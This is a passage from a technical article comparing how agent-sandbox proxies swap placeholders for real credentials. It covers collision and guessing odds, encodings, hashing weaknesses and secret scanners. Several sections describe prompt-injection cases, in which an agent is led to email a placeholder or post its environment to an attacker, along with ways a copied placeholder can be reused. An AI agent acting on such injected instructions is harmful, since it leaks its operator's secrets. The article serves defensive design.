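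Delimiters don't solve this problem, because documentation contains them too. NVIDIA's pages include `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_MCP_TOKEN` in full, and an agent that summarises those pages will rightly quote it. A random handle is safer because someone writing about agentkernel may mention its prefix, `AGENTKERNEL_PLACEHOLDER_`, but won't produce the 32 random characters after it unless they copy them.

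### A surrogate that is also a real key

A surrogate can match a key that a service has issued, but with random surrogates this practically never happens by chance. The tool agentsh accepts the template `ghp_{rand:36}`, which stands for GitHub's prefix and 36 random characters. If each character can be any letter or digit, there are 62^36, or about 3 × 10^64, possible surrogates. Even if GitHub had issued ten billion tokens in this format, the chance that a surrogate matches one would be about 3 × 10^−55.

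A placeholder is more likely to be a working key if a person chose it. An operator who needs a string that looks like a key may paste in an old one they believe is disabled, or a sample from a tutorial whose author never disabled it. If the key still works, the agent holds a real secret, and a request that bypasses the proxy succeeds on the wrong account instead of failing.

The proxy can also replace such a key when the agent is supposed to send it unchanged. For example, a customer might ask a support agent whether their key still works, when the operator has copied that key as a surrogate. The proxy swaps in the operator's key, the service accepts it, and the agent tells the customer that their key works. A uniqueness check catches a surrogate that matches a key in the operator's own store, but no tool can compare it with everyone else's keys. It is better to let the tool generate the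 random part of the surrogate.

### How many random characters are enough

Two random placeholders can also turn out identical. With *b* random bits there are 2^*b* possible strings. Among *n* placeholders there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^*b* of matching. The expected number of matching pairs, known as the birthday estimate, is therefore

*n*² / 2^(*b*+1).

The probability of at least one clash is about 1 − e^(−*x*), where *x* is the result. When *x* is small, this is roughly *x* itself.

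Ten hexadecimal characters give 40 bits. Among a million placeholders, the expected number of clashing pairs is then about 10^12 / 2^41 ≈ 0.455, which means a 36.5% chance of at least one clash. With 128 bits, as in agentkernel, the expected number is 10^12 / 2^129, or about 1.5 × 10^−27, which is negligible.

The case of a million applies to a hosting company that keeps all its customers' placeholders in one table. In a single sandbox with 20 secrets, even 40 bits give only about a 2 in ten billion chance of a clash, and a tool can rule one out by checking its table. Avoiding duplicates is therefore a weak reason to use very long placeholders, and a better one is to make them hard for outsiders to guess.

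### Encodings that hide the placeholder

A client may encode the placeholder before the proxy sees it. In Basic authentication, the base64 encoding makes `SECRET_1` look quite different under two user names:

- `ci:SECRET_1` becomes `Y2k6U0VDUkVUXzE=`
- `bot:SECRET_1` becomes `Ym90OlNFQ1JFVF8x`

Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so the characters that represent `SECRET_1` depend on where it starts in the text. Searching for one encoded version of the placeholder would miss the others. Some proxies, including OpenShell's, decode the header before they search it. Varlock has an option that lets the operator specify which secret is the user name and which is the password, and the proxy then writes the whole header from the real values without searching for a placeholder. Varlock's proxy also searches replies for the encoded header, since an agent could easily decode it.

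Clients percent-encode certain characters in web addresses, replacing them with a percent sign and a code. A colon may become `%3A`, so OpenShell's placeholder can arrive as `openshell%3Aresolve%3Aenv%3AKEY`. OpenShell decodes query parameters and path segments before it looks for placeholders. Agent Vault avoids the problem because it limits placeholders to characters that clients have no reason to encode: letters, digits, `_`, `-`, `.` and `~`. This rules out braces and angle brackets, which work well as delimiters in headers but poorly in addresses.

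The proxy also needs to encode the real secret. If a password contains `&` and the proxy puts it into a query string unchanged, the server reads everything after the `&` as another parameter. In a path, a value containing `/../` could send the request to a different page from the one the proxy checked. OpenShell and Varlock refuse such values in paths. agentkernel's replacement function inserts the value unchanged, so a password containing a quotation mark would break a JSON body.

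A long body may also reach the proxy in pieces, with a placeholder split between two of them. The source code of keyclaw, whose placeholders look like `{{KEYCLAW_SECRET_xxxx}}`, sets the longest complete placeholder at 41 characters and the longest partial one at 40. This presumably lets the program hold back the end of one piece until the next one arrives. fnox instead keeps the whole body in memory, up to 10 MiB by default.

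### Where a placeholder ends in a path

Telegram expects a bot's token in the path, directly after the word `bot`. In the example in NVIDIA's *manage providers*, the token is `123456:ABC-DEF`, and the request that reaches Telegram is `POST /bot123456:ABC-DEF/sendMessage`. The agent sends this instead:

`/botopenshell:resolve:env:TELEGRAM_BOT_TOKEN/sendMessage`

The proxy searches for the prefix `openshell:resolve:env:`, because no slash separates `bot` from the placeholder and comparing whole path segments would find nothing. It then reads the environment variable's name, which can contain only letters, digits and underscores, and stops at the first other character, here the slash. Because it reads the whole name, it doesn't confuse `SECRET_1` with `SECRET_10`. This method would fail with a service that put a letter or underscore straight after the token. In `<placeholder>_v2`, for instance,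 the proxy would treat `_v2` as part of the name and look for a secret that doesn't exist.

The first draft of pull request 984 left surrogates out of paths because a surrogate such as `748213:QxT-mLe` has no fixed beginning and no rule for where it ends. This is a difficulty because of how OpenShell reads paths. A substring search can still find the surrogate, since the proxy already has the complete string. Infisical's *proxied services* describes this approach, with Telegram as the example. The operator lists the path among the places to search, and the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it finds it there.

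The operator can also specify where the token appears in the address instead of what it looks like. Source code on docs.rs, a site that documents Rust software, includes a setting for a path pattern in which `{}` marks the credential's position. In a pattern like `/bot{}/sendMessage`, the text on either side of `{}` marks where the credential starts and ends.

### Varlock's limits on where a secret may go

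A proxy that checks only the destination can still leak a secret to a permitted service. In Varlock's example, a prompt injection causes the agent to send an email with the placeholder in its text. The request goes to the mail service's permitted host, so the proxy puts the real key into the email. Varlock therefore makes the operator choose where in a request the proxy may replace each placeholder, with a setting called `substituteIn`.

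By default, Varlock replaces placeholders only in headers. It skips several headers that services tend to log or pass on, including `cookie`, `referer` and `user-agent`, unless the operator names them. An operator can limit replacement to a single header with a setting such as `header:authorization`, which is worthwhile because some services forward headers they don't recognise to other companies.

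The operator has to name the body field where replacement is allowed. For example, `body:client_secret` permits replacement in the `client_secret` field of a JSON body or web form, but plain `body` is a configuration error. Varlock offers `body:*` for formats it can't parse, such as XML, but advises against using it on any endpoint that stores or repeats what it receives.

The proxy allows one replacement in each place the operator names. If the placeholder appears in both `Authorization` and `X-Note`, the default rule blocks the request, because all headers together count as one place and the proxy can't distinguish the real login from the other copy. If a service needs the key in two places, the operator names both. An attacker who can choose the position needs only one copy, so limiting copies isn't enough, and Varlock also requires a named field in the body.

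### The placeholder in the agent's own transcript

No attack is necessary for a placeholder to turn up in the body. Varlock's developers note that agents routinely quote their own environment variables in the conversation transcript, which they send to the model provider with every call. Suppose an agent has printed its environment while looking into an error. Its next request to Anthropic contains these two lines, among many others:

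```
x-api-key: vlk_placeholder_ANTHROPIC_API_KEY_7f3a
"output": "ANTHROPIC_API_KEY=vlk_placeholder_ANTHROPIC_API_KEY_7f3a"
```

The placeholder appears in the header that logs the agent in and again in the transcript in the request body. Under Varlock's default rule, the proxy replaces the placeholder in the header and forwards the transcript unchanged, and the audit log records that it skipped a copy in the body.

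A global find-and-replace would put the real key in both lines. Anthropic would accept the request, so the operator would see nothing wrong, but the model would have the real key in its context. If the model then copied that line into a settings file, the key would return to the sandbox inside a tool call. The proxy might catch it in the reply, but Varlock's filter, for example, covers only uncompressed text of up to 2 MB, according to its *Credential proxy* page. Once the real key is in the sandbox, the agent can send it to any host that network policy allows, because a proxy that looks for placeholders won't recognise it. The agent's copy of the transcript would still contain the placeholder, so the proxy would repeat the mistake on every later call.

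If the proxy checks destinations, this affects only secrets that belong to the model provider's host. agentkernel's replacement function doesn't check the host, so unless another part of the program does, a GitHub token in the same printout would also go to the model provider. Blaxel's *Proxy secrets injection* describes a proxy that limits each secret to a route but replaces `{{SECRET:name}}` in both headers and bodies. A transcript that quotes the model provider's own placeholder would therefore have this problem with Blaxel's proxy.

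Blocking every request that contains a stray placeholder would be safe but impractical, because an agent that had once printed its environment could no longer call its model. microsandbox's *Sandboxes that lie about their secrets* makes the same point about monitoring software that sends a record of the session to a trace store. The record contains placeholders, and the proxy should let the upload through without replacing them. By default, microsandbox searches only headers, including the encoded login in Basic authentication.

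Varlock's rules are less convenient when a service takes the key and free text in the same request body. For the search service Tavily, the operator would permit the placeholder in `body:api_key`. If the agent then searches for an error message that quotes its placeholder, the search text contains a second copy. Varlock replaces placeholders across the whole body at once and can't skip that copy, so it blocks the request and reports where it found the placeholder. The agent has to remove the placeholder from its search and try again, but a proxy that replaced both copies would have sent Tavily the key as a search term.

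## Who can use a guessed or copied placeholder

Placeholders end up in logs, transcripts and configuration files where strangers may read them, and some are predictable enough to guess. The harm a stranger can do with one depends on what the proxy checks besides the placeholder itself.

### When knowing the string is enough

The reasoning has four steps:

1. The proxy adds a secret to any request that passes its checks.
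2. Those checks can concern the string, the sender and the destination.
3. If the proxy identifies the sender by other means and knows which secrets that sender may use, a guessed string gives nobody new access. Permitted senders have the placeholder anyway, and the proxy refuses everyone else.
4. If the string is the only check, anyone who can reach the proxy and produce the string can use the secret. The placeholder then carries bearer authority at the proxy and is itself a secret.

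Checking a request's destination does not replace identifying its sender. A proxy that sends a GitHub token only to `api.github.com` prevents a thief from collecting the token elsewhere, but a stranger who can reach the proxy could still use the proxy to delete a repository.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the best-known case in which knowing a file's name was enough to get it overwritten. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user who had learned that name gave it as the file for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no right to change the file, but the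 operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

A substituting proxy is in much the same position as that compiler, because it holds the operator's secrets and acts on strings that other programs supply. Suppose a program is allowed to use only `GITHUB_READ_TOKEN` but sends the placeholder for `GITHUB_WRITE_TOKEN`. If the proxy checks only that it has a secret with that name, the program can get write access by guessing the name.

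Tymshare first let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this property "no designation without authority". The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. With access control lists, by contrast, anyone may know a resource's name, and a list determines who may use it. OpenShell's named references follow the access-list approach, while a random handle accepted from any sender works like a capability.

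Programs can store and copy capabilities as ordinary data, without the operating system guarding them. *Using Sparse Capabilities in a Distributed Operating System* (Tanenbaum, Mullender and van Renesse, 1986) describes Amoeba, a system that works this way. Each capability has 128 bits: 48 for the server's address, 24 for the object's number, 8 for the permissions and 48 for a random number. In the simplest version, the server allows an operation if the random number matches the one in its table. The owner can cancel every copy at once by having the server change the random number in its table.

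A random handle works the same way, with the proxy's table in place of the server's.

### What four existing designs check

OpenShell relies on checks other than the placeholder string. According to NVIDIA, a sandbox receives credentials only from the providers that the operator attached to it, so an attacker gains nothing by guessing the name of any other credential. The proxy also checks which program is making the request, but this check is weaker when the permitted program is an interpreter. If policy allows Node.js to contact GitHub, a malicious package running in Node.js would presumably pass the check too.

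The sandboxing tool nono separates naming a credential from having permission to use it. In version 0.7.0 (nono_proxy's *reverse.rs*), the agent sends its request to an address such as `http://localhost:PORT/openai/v1/chat`. The proxy uses the word `openai`, which anyone could guess, to choose the credential. The agent also sends a session token where the API key would normally go. The proxy returns a 401 error if the token is wrong and otherwise puts the real credential in the request.

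One session token covers all the services, so a token copied from a log of OpenAI requests also works for GitHub if the operator has configured both. A separate token for each service would limit such a leak to one service. Separate tokens would help less if the agent printed its whole environment, since that would reveal all of them.

sproxy limits each handle by host and session, but its documentation describes no check on which program sent an HTTP request. It does describe a command, `sproxy env`, that prints the settings another shell needs to join the live session. Another program running under the same user account could presumably run that command and get the handles without guessing anything. If sproxy's readable placeholders, such as `{{GITHUB_TOKEN}}`, work in the same session, the random characters add little protection against someone who can reach the proxy, because that person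 can guess the readable form.

A copied Tokenizer seal is usually useless without the caller's password. But a client that holds the seal normally holds the password too, so a program that can read one can probably read both. The password also has to be hard to guess, because an attacker who has a seal and can reach the proxy could try a list of common passwords. The README's sample password, `trustno1`, is on many such lists.

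On Fly.io's own platform, *Tokenizer* suggests tying the seal to one machine instead of using a password. It also advises against giving the proxy a public internet address, because the proxy will forward traffic to private addresses. Following this advice also keeps most thieves from reaching the proxy.

### The odds of guessing a handle

Suppose an attacker tries *q* different strings against a proxy with *n* live handles, each containing *b* random bits. Each attempt has *n* chances in 2^*b* of matching a handle, so the probability of at least one match is at most

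*qn* / 2^*b*.

When this number is small, it is also a good estimate. At a thousand attempts a second for a year, *q* is about 3.2 × 10^10, which gives these odds:

| Random bits per handle | One sandbox with 20 handles | A shared table with a million handles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44% | Practically certain |
| 48 | 1 in 450 | Practically certain |
| 64 | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 585 |
| 128 | 1 in 5 × 10^26 | 1 in 10^22 |

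With 40 bits and a million handles, the attacker would find the first match in about 18 minutes on average. Amoeba's 48 bits would also be too few for a table of that size. agentkernel's 128 bits are ample in either case, as are the 178 bits in the sample Slack surrogate. A named reference such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` is very easy to guess, because it would probably appear in a list of a few hundred common variable names.

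The operator may notice the attempts long before a year has passed. nono records each refused request in its audit log. But a proxy that only searches for known strings would forward a wrong guess as ordinary text, so the operator might see nothing unusual in its log.

The formula assumes that a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right answer. An ordinary comparison of two strings stops at the first character that differs, so a guess with a correct beginning takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who could measure this difference perfectly could find a token of 64 hexadecimal characters one character at a time, in at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 attempts instead of up to 2^256. Real measurements are noisy, so the attack would take many more attempts. nono_proxy rules it out by using a comparison that takes the same time wherever the strings differ.

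### Using a stolen placeholder through the same proxy

Even a random placeholder doesn't help once someone has copied it. A common objection to placeholders is that if a prompt injection can get an agent to reveal a real key, it can also get the agent to reveal the placeholder. The thief can then send the placeholder through the same proxy, which can't tell the thief from the agent because the string is valid. If the agent also holds a password for the proxy, the thief can ask for that too.

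The objection is correct about the string, but the thief also needs a way to reach the proxy. If the proxy accepts connections only from the agent's own machine, a thief elsewhere on the internet can't use a copied placeholder. If a hosting company runs one proxy for all its customers, and that proxy accepts any valid placeholder without identifying the sender, the thief can rent a sandbox there and use the copy. Similarly, if a company's agents share such a proxy, one compromised agent could use placeholders stolen from another.

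The simplest remedy is a proxy that only the sandbox can reach. Similarly, in the capability systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a program can pass a capability only to someone it can already contact, so controlling the connections controls the spread. A placeholder's spread is much harder to control because an agent can post it on any website that network policy allows, but the operator can still control who connects to the proxy.

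The proxy's listening address is easy to get wrong. A proxy on a laptop that listens on all network interfaces may accept requests from other people on the same Wi-Fi. If it listens only on `localhost`, those people can't reach it, but every program on the laptop may still be able to, including those outside the sandbox. In nono, the session token keeps those programs out.

**A separate identity for the caller** allows several agents to share a proxy. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, only the server proves its identity. Mutual TLS also requires the client to prove that it holds a private key, without sending the key. If the agent can read the key, a prompt injection could get it to reveal the key as well as the placeholder, so a small helper program outside the agent's reach has to hold the key and make the connection.

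Amoeba's designers considered a similar attack, in which an intruder copies a message and resends it from another machine. In one version of their system, every pair of machines has its own encryption key, and the server chooses the key by the sender's network address. Tanenbaum and colleagues assume that the intruder can't forge this address, because the network hardware supplies it. If the intruder resends the message, the server decrypts the capability in it with the wrong key and gets nonsense. A seal tied to one Fly.io machine also relies on the platform to identify the sender more reliably than the sender's own data can.

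**A short life** limits how long a stolen handle works. This protects very well against someone who finds a handle in last month's log, but an automated attack can use a fresh handle within seconds, and an agent's session may last for hours.

| Attacker with a copy | Does a private proxy stop them? | Does a caller identity stop them? | Does a short life stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader of an old log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
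| An outsider with a fresh copy | Yes | Yes | Only after the handle expires |
| Another agent on the same network | Yes, if it can't connect | Yes | Only after the handle expires |
| A program on the same machine but outside the sandbox | Only if it can't connect | Yes, if it can't read the key or use the helper | Only after the handle expires |
| Hostile code in the sandbox | No | No | No |

Hostile code in the sandbox can use the placeholder just as the agent does. A malicious package can read it from the environment, connect to the proxy and send a request through the same helper as the agent while the session is live. OpenShell's check on the calling program may stop it, but only if the code runs in a program that the policy doesn't allow. Other defences have to limit what the credential can do, or have a person approve the most dangerous requests.

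Placeholders still reduce the damage when malicious code runs on a machine that can use them. If the credentials stolen in the Nx attack had been placeholders behind private proxies, the code could have misused the accounts while it was running, but the thieves could not have used the placeholders after losing access to the machines.

For one person running agents on one machine, a private proxy provides most of the protection and takes little effort. A shared proxy needs to identify its callers. Short-lived placeholders help in both cases, mainly because old logs tend to survive for years and nobody checks them all.

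### Working back from the placeholder to the secret

Someone who has a copy of the placeholder but cannot reach the proxy may still try to work out the secret from it. They cannot succeed if the tool chose the placeholder at random, because a random placeholder contains no information about the secret.

Other tools compute the placeholder from the secret, so the same secret always gets the same placeholder. This helps in keyclaw, which removes secrets from text on its way to a model provider. The same key may appear many times in one conversation, and the repeated placeholder lets the model tell that all the copies are one key. keyclaw still needs a table to get from the placeholder back to the secret.

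In version 0.2.1, keyclaw takes up to five characters from the start of the secret, skipping most punctuation. It then adds the first 64 bits of the secret's SHA-256 hash, written as 16 hexadecimal digits. SHA-256 is a standard public function, and keyclaw adds no key or random value to the input. If the secret were `password`, the placeholder would be:

`{{KEYCLAW_SECRET_passw_5e884898da280471}}`

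This allows the guessing attack that zerobox avoids by not hashing its secrets. The attacker hashes each entry in a list of common passwords and compares the first 64 bits. For a list of a billion candidates, the expected number of wrong entries that match by accident is

10^9 / 2^64 ≈ 5.4 × 10^−11,

or about one in 18 billion. A match is therefore as good as proof. A modern graphics card can compute billions of these hashes a second, so the whole search takes about a second, and the attacker can reuse the results on every other keyclaw placeholder they find.

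The five leading characters make the search even easier. A random password of eight lowercase letters and digits has 36^8 (about 2.8 trillion) possibilities, but only 36^3 (46,656) remain if the first five characters are visible.

Long API keys can't be guessed this way. For a classic GitHub token, the five visible characters are `ghp_` and one random character. The other 35 characters have about 5 × 10^62 possible combinations, far too many to try. keyclaw finds secrets by looking for known patterns and random-looking text, so it may not often replace a very weak password. The design is still hard to defend, because a small change would remove the problem.

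The tool could instead use a keyed hash such as HMAC, which combines the secret with a key that only the proxy knows. The same secret would still give the same placeholder, but an outsider couldn't compute the hash of a guess. The tool would also have to leave out the five leading characters, since they appear in plain text beside the hash. If the key leaked, attackers could test guesses against all the old placeholders.

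Identical placeholders in two logs would also still show that they stand for the same secret. Using a different key for each sandbox would hide this when the logs come from different sandboxes, but a random handle hides it without a key.

### Format-preserving encryption

Format-preserving encryption turns a string into another of the same length and alphabet, which makes it a natural candidate for surrogates. The method that the US standards agency NIST specifies, FF1, works as follows:

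1. It splits the string into two halves and treats each as a number.
2. It feeds one half through a function built on the AES cipher, together with the key.
3. It adds the result to the other half, wrapping round so that the length stays the same, and swaps the halves.
4. It does this ten times. Anyone with the key can reverse the process by subtracting instead of adding.

For a GitHub token, the proxy could keep `ghp_` and encrypt the other 36 characters. The result would pass any check of prefix, length and alphabet, and the proxy could recover the real token without a lookup table.

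Every string of the right shape decrypts to something, so if a customer gives the agent a real GitHub token to test, the proxy can't tell it from a surrogate and would "decrypt" it into a useless string. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025) describes adding fixed characters before encryption, which an altered string will reproduce only by chance when decrypted. With four fixed characters from an alphabet of 62, an unrelated string would pass about once in 62^4, or 14.8 million, times. But the surrogate would then be four characters longer than a real token, so it could fail the length check the method was meant to satisfy.

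Identical secrets also get identical surrogates unless the proxy varies an extra input called the tweak, which doesn't have to be secret. Dworkin and Mouha describe a database of 100 million card numbers in which only the middle six digits are encrypted. About 100 cards share each six-digit value. With one tweak for the whole database, those cards would all have the same encrypted digits, so someone who learned the middle digits of one card would know them for the rest. If each card's other ten digits serve as its tweak, the encrypted values will almost certainly differ. An agent proxy could use the sandbox's ID as the tweak.

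Short secrets are also a problem. The February 2025 draft revision raised the minimum number of possible inputs from a hundred to a million after researchers found attacks on small sets. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, which is too few, while a GitHub token has far more than the minimum. According to Dworkin and Mouha, the draft also drops a second method, FF3, because of a weakness in how FF3 handles tweaks. The latest final edition, Dworkin (2016), still includes FF3, so a developer who follows it could choose a method that NIST now intends to withdraw.

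| How the tool makes the placeholder | Can an outsider test a guessed secret? | What happens if the tool's key leaks? | Does the proxy need a table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | No | There is no key | Yes |
| Plain hash | Yes | There is no key | Yes |
| Keyed hash | No | Anyone can test guesses | Yes |
| Format-preserving encryption | No | Anyone can decrypt the secret | No |

Random characters are the best choice for almost every proxy, since a template can give them any shape a client requires. A keyed hash suits a tool like keyclaw that has to recognise the same secret repeatedly. Format-preserving encryption lets the proxy work without a lookup table, but a leaked key exposes every secret, as it does with a seal. Unlike a seal, the surrogate has no room for rules about who may use it and where.

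## Placeholders that are used outside the proxy

A placeholder can end up outside the proxy without anyone stealing it. It may go out in a request that the proxy doesn't read, or stay in a file that someone else opens months later.

### How a placeholder gets past the proxy

Some requests never reach the proxy because the client ignores the standard proxy settings. Others pass through it without being decrypted. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the company's firewall reads only the host name of an ordinary connection. It decrypts traffic only for domains where the operator has configured it to add headers or forward requests, so a placeholder sent anywhere else would arrive unchanged. An agent can also send a placeholder to a host that the operator hasn't approved for that secret.

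Placeholders can also spread more slowly, through files. An agent may copy a placeholder from a project's settings into a generated configuration file, a test or a commit. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* describes real keys spreading the same way. The project then contains a string that works only behind one proxy. If a colleague runs the project's script on a laptop, the script sends the placeholder to GitHub and gets a "401 Unauthorized" error. If the agent had written the variable's name instead, the script would have used the colleague's own token.

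Aembit's *Integrate through Agent Proxy* tells developers that the placeholder never reaches the target service, but this can be true only of requests that the proxy handles.

### Discord and code 4004

Issue 913 in OpenShell's repository, from April 2026, describes a Discord bot that never came online. A Discord bot opens a WebSocket to `gateway.discord.gg` and logs in by sending an IDENTIFY message containing its token. This bot's message contained the placeholder `openshell:resolve:env:DISCORD_BOT_TOKEN` instead, and Discord closed the connection with code 4004 (authentication failed).

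The proxy could not replace the placeholder because NemoClaw's policy set `tls: skip` for that host, which makes OpenShell pass the connection through without decrypting it. The person who reported the fault tested this by writing the real token into OpenClaw's settings file and changing nothing else. The bot then connected, but the agent's sandbox now held the real token.

NemoClaw skipped decryption because it appeared to break the Discord connection. In March, deepujain (2026) reported that when OpenShell inspected the connection, Discord never sent its opening message and the client timed out after 30 seconds. deepujain attributed this to Discord detecting the interception. But OpenShell was then treating the connection as ordinary web requests, so it may have mishandled the WebSocket.

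The issue listed three possible fixes. OpenShell could decrypt the connection and rewrite the login message, let programs in the sandbox request the real value, or put the real token in the environment from the start. Only the first keeps the token from the agent. It is close to what ericksoa built in May, though that version covers any text message, not just Discord's login.

An operator now has to avoid `tls: skip` for the connection, since NVIDIA says that such tunnels remain opaque, and turn on `websocket_credential_rewrite`, which is off by default. OpenShell then replaces placeholders in the text messages that the client sends after the server has accepted the WebSocket. It relays binary messages unchanged. Discord also accepts a binary format, so a client that used it would probably get code 4004 again.

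In *NemoClaw v0.0.40*, the announcement of the release that included this change, ericksoa warned that messaging still needed real-world testing on Slack, Discord and Telegram. By 12 June, NVIDIA had described a Discord set-up in which OpenClaw holds a placeholder and the proxy supplies the token. If that works as described, Discord does accept intercepted connections, and deepujain's explanation was probably wrong.

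### Rejecting the request or forwarding it

When the proxy finds a placeholder it isn't allowed to replace, it can reject the request or forward the placeholder unchanged. OpenShell rejects the request with a 403 error and the reason `credential_endpoint_mismatch`. In 21st.dev's agent sandboxes, the proxy makes its replacements and then drops any request that still contains a recognisable placeholder, according to the company's *Security & limits*. Varlock forwards the placeholder unchanged if it is in a part of the request where the operator hasn't allowed replacement.

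Rejecting a placeholder produces a much better error message than forwarding it. With OpenShell, the operator learns that the credential isn't tied to that host. When a proxy forwards the placeholder, the error comes from a service that doesn't recognize placeholders. Discord's code 4004 suggests a bad token, so the natural response is to issue a new one, which fails in the same way. An agent can misread such an error too.

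A forwarded placeholder also ends up in logs that the operator doesn't control. This matters most when the placeholder contains a readable name and is sent to an unknown site. microsandbox includes the variable's name in its placeholders and relies on blocking unknown destinations to avoid revealing which credentials the agent has. The service may also treat repeated login attempts with a placeholder as an attack and limit the account or the address they come from.

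The argument for forwarding a placeholder is that the string is harmless and the agent can keep working. People and agents also have good reasons to quote placeholders. Any report of the Discord fault had to include `openshell:resolve:env:DISCORD_BOT_TOKEN`, and a proxy that rejected every request containing that string would have stopped an agent from filing one. A proxy can also log what it forwards. Varlock writes one `skipped-placeholder` entry per secret for each request, listing the parts of the request where the placeholder appeared.

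In practice, the two products behave more alike than their rules suggest. OpenShell doesn't search request bodies unless the operator turns that on, so a conversation transcript that quotes a placeholder presumably passes through undetected. Varlock rejects some stray copies, such as a second copy in the same place.

By default, Varlock's proxy lets the agent connect to hosts that have no rule, and Varlock says it tunnels those connections through untouched. If a prompt injection gets the agent to post its environment to an attacker's site, the proxy can't detect the placeholders and so can't record them, although this is when a record would be most useful. The `strict` setting closes this gap by blocking any request that no rule allows.

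microsandbox lets the operator choose a response for each secret. The options in its source code, as published on microsandbox's page at docs.rs, are to block the request silently, block it and log a warning, block it and shut down the sandbox, or let named hosts receive the bare placeholder. In one test, a token for `api.github.com` may also go to `api.anthropic.com` as a placeholder, which is what an agent needs if its transcript quotes the string. Shutting down makes sense for a sandbox that builds software for release. If an install script there tries to send the publishing token to an unknown host, the operator can no longer trust anything the sandbox has built.

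Handling placeholders according to their destination seems better than applying one policy everywhere. A placeholder sent to an unapproved host is usually a mistake or an attempted theft, so blocking it does little harm. A placeholder in the text of a request to an approved host is more often a quotation, so the proxy can forward it and keep a record. If the proxy can't resolve a placeholder in a login header, the login will fail even at an approved host, so the proxy can return its own error, which is easier to understand.

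### What a stranger makes of the string

If the agent commits its settings file to a public repository, anyone who finds a named reference such as `openshell:resolve:env:GITHUB_TOKEN` can see that it isn't a key. They can search for the phrase, find NVIDIA's documentation and understand what happened. They may learn from the name which services the agent uses, but they have no key to try at GitHub and no leak to report.

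A surrogate is more confusing because it looks like a leaked key. A stranger who tries it gets the same refusal as with an expired or revoked key. An honest finder may report it, and the security team may then revoke the agent's real token as a precaution, needlessly stopping the agent's work. Someone with access to the proxy's table can look the string up, but if the tool makes new surrogates for every session, the entry may be gone by then. Keeping a list of old surrogates would help, and the list would contain no real secrets.

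The same confusion affects the colleague with the laptop. They can see why the script fails if it contains a named reference, but if it contains a surrogate, they are likely to think the token has expired and paste in a working one. The next person to edit the file could then commit the working token.

A sealed secret looks like a few hundred random characters, so a stranger will probably ignore it, and a scanner that searches for the prefixes of known keys won't find it. But it contains the real secret, so if the proxy's private key leaks, the operator may need to find every copy. This is difficult with Tokenizer because its seals have no common prefix to search for. A recognisable variable name, such as `SEALED_GITHUB_TOKEN`, would at least make the copies in settings files easier to find.

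### GitHub's checksum and secret scanners

GitHub changed its token format to help secret scanners, which are programs that search code for leaked keys. The old tokens were 40 hexadecimal digits, so they looked the same as the SHA-1 hashes found throughout most code repositories. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced new tokens with a prefix for each type, such as `ghp_` for personal access tokens and `gho_` for OAuth tokens. GitHub expected the prefix alone to reduce the false positive rate of secret scanning to 0.5%.

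The last six characters of the new tokens are a checksum. keyhog, an open-source scanner, includes code for checking it, which shows how a valid token is put together:

1. Start with `ghp_` and 30 random letters and digits.
2. Compute the CRC32 of those 30 characters. This is a standard error-detecting code, and the result is a number below 2^32.
3. Write the number in base 62, using digits and both cases of letters, and add leading zeros if it has fewer than six characters.
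4. Put the result at the end, which makes 40 characters in all.

Six characters are enough to encode the 32-bit checksum because they allow 62^6 combinations, about 57 billion, and the checksum has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion. Five characters would allow only 916 million combinations. A scanner can recompute the checksum and discard any string whose ending is wrong, without contacting GitHub.

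CRC32 uses no key, so a tool that makes surrogates can compute a valid checksum as easily as GitHub can. But for any 30 characters, only one of the 62^6 possible endings is correct, so a random template like agentsh's `ghp_{rand:36}` produces a token with a valid checksum about once in 57 billion tries.

The tool therefore has a choice, and its effect depends on what other software checks:

| Who examines the surrogate | Valid checksum | Invalid checksum |
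|---|---|---|
| A client that checks only the prefix or length | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| A client that checks the checksum | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| A scanner that checks only the pattern | Raises an alarm | Raises an alarm |
| A scanner that checks the checksum | Raises an alarm | Can dismiss it |
| A scanner that asks GitHub whether the token works | Can mark it as inactive | Can mark it as inactive |

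Some scanners already check whether a token is valid. GitGuardian's *GitHub access token* lists a validity check for GitHub's classic tokens, in both the old and new formats. GitHub introduced its own check in January 2023, and in *Remediation made simple* (2023) it promised the same for the keys of more than 100 partner companies. These checks show that a surrogate doesn't work, but they give the same result for a real key that has been revoked, so a person may still have to investigate. A scanner that runs on the developer's machine before each commit may not contact GitHub at all, so it may block a commit because of a surrogate with a valid checksum.

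A blocked commit is at least a useful sign that the agent has copied a value where it should have used a variable. But developers who often see alarms about fake keys learn to override them, and may eventually override one about a real key. An alarm can also name the wrong company. Semgrep's *Secrets Story* points out that DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older ones both begin with `sk-` and have similar formats, so an operator could get a warning about a DeepSeek key when the agent has no DeepSeek account.

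Some companies automatically revoke leaked tokens. Vercel does this for any of its tokens that GitHub's scanner finds in public code, according to its *New token formats and secret scanning*. This should do no harm if the leaked token is a surrogate, since Vercel never issued it and has nothing to revoke. The real token at the proxy keeps working.

An invalid checksum is the better default. None of the client libraries discussed earlier checks GitHub's checksum, so a valid one would usually cause false alarms without any benefit. A tool can ensure the checksum is invalid by computing the correct one and using a different value. If a client does check, the operator can switch to a valid checksum for that client alone.

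This works only for tokens whose format is public. The Apache Software Foundation's *Draft ASF token standard FAQ* notes that GitHub has not documented the format of its later, fine-grained tokens and suggests that they may no longer use CRC32. It also reports no evidence that GitHub checks CRC32 when it scans for other organisations' tokens. For most services, a scanner can therefore check only the prefix, length and alphabet, so a good surrogate matches all three.

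### Markers that show a string is fake

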